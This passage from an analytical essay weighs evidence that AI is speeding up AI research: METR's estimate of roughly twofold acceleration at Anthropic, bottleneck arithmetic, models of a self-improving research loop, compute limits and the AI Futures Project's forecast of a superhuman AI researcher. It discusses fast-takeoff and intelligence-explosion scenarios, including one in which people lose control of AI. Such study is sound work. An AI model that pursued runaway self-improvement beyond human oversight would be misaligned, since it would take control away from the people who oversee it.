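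The same caution applies to code. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of its code contributions in September. That figure measures activity rather than research output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate research output from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output if each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. His assumption is generous, because people who can get code with almost no effort will ask for code they would not have bothered to write.

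### An outside estimate of progress

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looked at internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main calculation, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

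This measures progress, some of which may not come from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taking 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives a research speedup of about 1.7.

That figure could easily be wrong. METR got estimates of the overall acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyzed the benchmarks in other reasonable ways, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The tasks were well specified, with answers that a computer or a person can check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and reports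 that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of research from before AI contributed much to it, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had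 already crossed the threshold. The estimates vary too widely to tell which side of the threshold the company is on.

Altman made his claim in June 2025, which falls within METR's baseline period, the stretch of slower progress against which it measured the later acceleration. METR thought that AI probably played a smaller part than other causes when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI may already have been contributing something during the baseline period, but the clearest evidence that AI was speeding up AI research dates from 2026.

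### What a tenfold speedup would require

Altman's essay imagines doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month. A simple formula shows how far a twofold speedup is from that. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of the work go *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *s* and the faster part now takes *s*/*k*, so:

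speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does half the work ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, a speedup of about 1.8. The other half, now the bottleneck, takes up 91 percent of the new total. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speedup would be only two.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed of that share | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|---|
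| 50% | 10 times faster | 1.8 |
| 50% | Instant | 2 |
| 90% | 2 times faster | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 times faster | 5.3 |
| 90% | Instant | 10 |
| 99.2% | Instant | About 120 |

Doing a decade's research in a year requires a tenfold speedup. If AI did its share of the work instantly, that share would have to be at least 90 percent, and if AI took any time, the share would have to be larger. Doing a decade's research in a month requires a 120-fold speedup, so less than 1 percent of the original work could continue at the old pace.

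The table also shows why a speedup of 1.8 is hard to interpret. AI could be doing half the work very fast and be unable to speed up the rest, in which case the overall speedup can't exceed 2. Or it could be giving modest help with 90 percent of the work, in which case the speedup could rise toward 10 as the tools improve. Anthropic's figures look more like the second case, since more than 90 percent of its research work involved at least collaboration with AI. But its index weights tasks by human working time, so it doesn't count the time researchers spend waiting for a training run to finish.

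OpenAI singled out computing power as a bottleneck that may grow more important as others shrink. An episode that August suggests it was already scarce. New security rules restricted work on Astra models, and the computing power allocated to the affected experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the machines, making up for about 85 percent of the drop. A company with spare computers would have had less reason to fill the gap so quickly.

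Human judgment is the other likely bottleneck, given how little planning OpenAI's agents did, but AI was improving here too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. However, choosing a next step within a project is easier than choosing the project, which is closer to what researchers mean by planning.

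The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they can adapt, for instance by having agents check an idea more carefully before using a week of computing power on it. This may be why METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the optimists and the economists who expect a shortage of computing power to stop the process early. He argues that a speedup of about two without much more computing power rules out the strictest versions of the economists' view, but that the shortage could still begin to slow research a little later, the version he had always found most plausible.

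## Whether a loop that starts slowly stays slow

By late 2026, the best evidence suggested that AI was making research at one leading company about twice as fast. That speedup could stay near twofold for a decade or reach tenfold the following year. Altman's larger claim, that the transition will be manageable, depends on which happens.

### Gradual, smooth and gentle

Altman calls the singularity "gentle" in his title and "one smooth curve" in his text, and Kahn placed him among those who expect a slow takeoff. These are separate claims. A slow takeoff lasts years, a smooth one has no sudden jumps, and a gentle one does people little harm. A smooth takeoff could take only four months, and one that took fifteen years could still end with people losing control of AI.

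Even a slow takeoff can be quick by ordinary standards. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, which is closer to the usual rate, doubling takes more than twenty years. Christiano's definition also allows the one-year doubling to follow immediately after the four-year one. Because the definition is based on world output, AI inside a company could improve a great deal before the takeoff was measurable.

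Altman's smooth curve is an exponential, which grows by the same factor in every equal period and so looks the same from every point. But a curve with a vertical asymptote, a date at which it would reach infinity, is also smooth until then. One example is 10/(10 − *t*), with *t* in years, which doubles after five years, again after another two and a half, and again after another one and a quarter. The table compares it with an exponential that doubles every five years.

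| Year | Exponential | Curve with an asymptote at year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 100 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first five years, and halfway through them the explosive curve is slightly behind. Altman's reminder that people lived through 2020 to 2025 without an upheaval is consistent with both curves.

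It is just as easy to assume wrongly that accelerating growth will keep accelerating. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes that world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that under a famous 1960 model it would reach infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and a 2019 United Nations projection shows population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

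### A model of the loop

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a study for the research organization Forethought, models two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, so the next improvement comes sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work.

The model assumes that computing power is fixed, that AI does all the research, and that research effort is proportional to software quality, so doubling the quality is like doubling the number of researchers. The returns to research, *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort, counted from the start of the field.

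One doubling of quality therefore takes 1/*r* doublings of total effort, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/*r*). It follows that each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are now doing it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1). If the first doubling takes 12 months:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Successive doublings, in months | Quality after 41 months |
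|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | About 11 times the start |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 | A little over 4 times the start |

With *r* = 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 41 months, however many doublings there are. Eth and Davidson don't expect software to become infinitely good, because *r* must fall as software approaches physical limits. But the tenth doubling would finish just before month 40, making software about a thousand times better than at the start.

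The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but its initial speed depends on how long the first doubling takes. Fully automated research might start much faster than in this example, so it could be hard to manage even if progress then slows. Eth and Davidson also try a first doubling of one month with *r* = 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They consider that roughly comparable to the overall pace of AI progress when they wrote, but starting from AI that can already do all AI research.

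Estimates of *r* are rough. The research group Epoch compared gains in the efficiency of image recognition with the number of people publishing in the field, and got a central value of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central values for other areas ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust upward by perhaps a factor of two for improvements made after a model's initial training, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess is 1 to 4, "with high uncertainty". The measurements alone don't exclude a value below 1. The adjustments make such a value unlikely, but they are based on judgment.

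The model doesn't fit the larval stage. People still do part of the research, so doubling the quality of AI doesn't double the total research effort, and the part AI can't speed up limits overall progress. Companies are also hiring and buying computers, which adds progress from outside the loop. According to Cotra, a faster pace is also hard to sustain at this stage because it uses up easy ideas faster, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace.

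### How long one turn of the loop takes

Eth and Davidson's formula treats improvement as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) objects that each turn of the loop takes time, because it involves designing, training and deploying the next system. Each turn adds a finite amount, and only a finite number of turns can fit before a given date unless they keep getting shorter. Growth can therefore reach a vertical asymptote only if the time per turn approaches zero.

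The time each turn takes also has to shrink quickly enough for there to be an asymptote. If successive turns take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however much each turn adds.

Ord thinks each turn of the loop probably has a minimum time. An agent can redesign the program around a language model in seconds, but better initial training takes months, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while machines replace people in the loop, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

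Ord's argument makes a true runaway less likely but doesn't make a fast takeoff unlikely. Growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time if each turn of the loop multiplies ability by more than the last one did. In the *r* = 2 example, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days, so a loop with three-month turns could keep up only by fitting several doublings into each turn. Ord also warns that a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

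### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad doubts that such growth could last. He is criticizing a strong hypothesis, in which AI improves faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model he cites, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that claims this extraordinary need equally strong evidence, which their defenders haven't supplied.

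He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. His best example is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research productivity behind it fell by a factor of 18, and the industry maintained the pace only by spending far more on research.

Eth and Davidson's model already includes this effect, since *r* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Moore's law is good evidence for their view. Forty-three years at one doubling every two years is about 21 doublings, and an eighteenfold rise in research effort is about four, which gives an *r* of around 5. The industry had to pay for its additional researchers, whereas in an automated loop each improvement would supply more of them. So progress can accelerate while research productivity falls, provided that each doubling of quality needs less than twice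 the research of the one before.

Thorstad's other reasons include bottlenecks, according to Harris's summary of the paper. A commenter on the summary replied that the inputs to AI progress can substitute for each other. For example, researchers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Another commenter defended the paper, saying it never treats diminishing returns as decisive, only as one of five reasons to demand a strong argument.

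That demand is reasonable for growth over many orders of magnitude, where nobody has data. It is less reassuring about the next few years, because a twentyfold or hundredfold improvement that then leveled off would be consistent with Thorstad's main thesis and could still be far from gentle.

### Whether computing power sets the limit

The bottleneck that matters most to a software-only loop is computing power for experiments, since the loop adds researchers but no chips.

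Cotra makes the simple assumption that software progress depends equally on research labor and on computing power for experiments. Multiplying labor alone then multiplies progress by the square root of that factor, so ten times the labor gives about 3.2 times the progress. She worked backward from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Training compute had contributed no more than before, so software must have been improving two to three times as fast. That would take four to nine times the labor, or perhaps ten after allowing for the easy ideas already used up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, though people are poor judges of their own speedup.

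If the same square root is applied to the model of the loop, doubling software quality raises research effort by a factor of only 1.4. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2, rather than above 1. In the case that ran away in 41 months, software quality now doubles steadily every 12 months. Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r*, 1 to 4, includes values on both sides of the new threshold.

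They reply to this objection that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that requirement fell as fast as software improved, the threshold would return to 1. But Davidson acknowledges that some new algorithms may help only in larger training runs, which a company with fixed computing power couldn't do. How far the loop gets also depends on how much further software can improve on the existing chips. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate this, among other quantities, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* in August 2025.

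After METR's report, Davidson concluded that better AI was adding research labor much faster than he had thought, but he still considered it plausible that computing power would cap the speedup at several times the pace of 2026. METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks might have helped settle this, but Anthropic redacted it. Davidson thought the evidence favored accelerating progress but said it "could still go either way".

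### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project expects the fast course. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only even odds that it would happen before 2029.

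The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues took a research speedup of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. So they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and in the median one the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out further acceleration from automation, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

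The forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain number. The group read METR's report as allowing an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with AI causing about 80 percent of the acceleration as METR guessed, the research speedup would be only about 1.24. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so that result would have surprised few people. The model may also be wrong if it gave the observed speedup a very low probability, and the futures that survive the filter may share the fault. The group looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion.

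The AI Futures Project had also moved its forecasts the other way. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the expected date for fully automated coding back by three to five years, largely because the group now expected less speedup before full automation. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The group had lowered its estimate of early speedup, but METR then found such a speedup at Anthropic. That is a good reason to shorten the forecast, though one year of data from one company can't fix the date to within months. Davidson, who accepts most of the same evidence, was less confident than the group that progress would keep accelerating.

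### Telling a gradual course from a fast one

Some observations would separate the two courses well before world output showed a difference.

| What to watch | Gradual course | Fast course |
|---|---|---|
| Time for software quality to double on the same chips | Steady or lengthening | Shorter with each doubling |
| Time from one generation of models to the next | Settles at a floor of some months | Keeps falling |
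| Research speedup while computing power grows at its old rate | Levels off at a few times the old pace | Keeps rising |
| Who decides what to research at the end of 2027 | Mostly people | Mostly AI |

The last row tests the AI Futures Project's forecast directly, provided that companies don't deliberately slow down. The other rows need several readings. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Three such months would be evidence of acceleration but little evidence of where it ends, because a curve with no asymptote can produce the same figures as a curve that has one.

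Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long each turn of the loop takes, for initial training and for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't work this out from product launches, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included the unreleased models.
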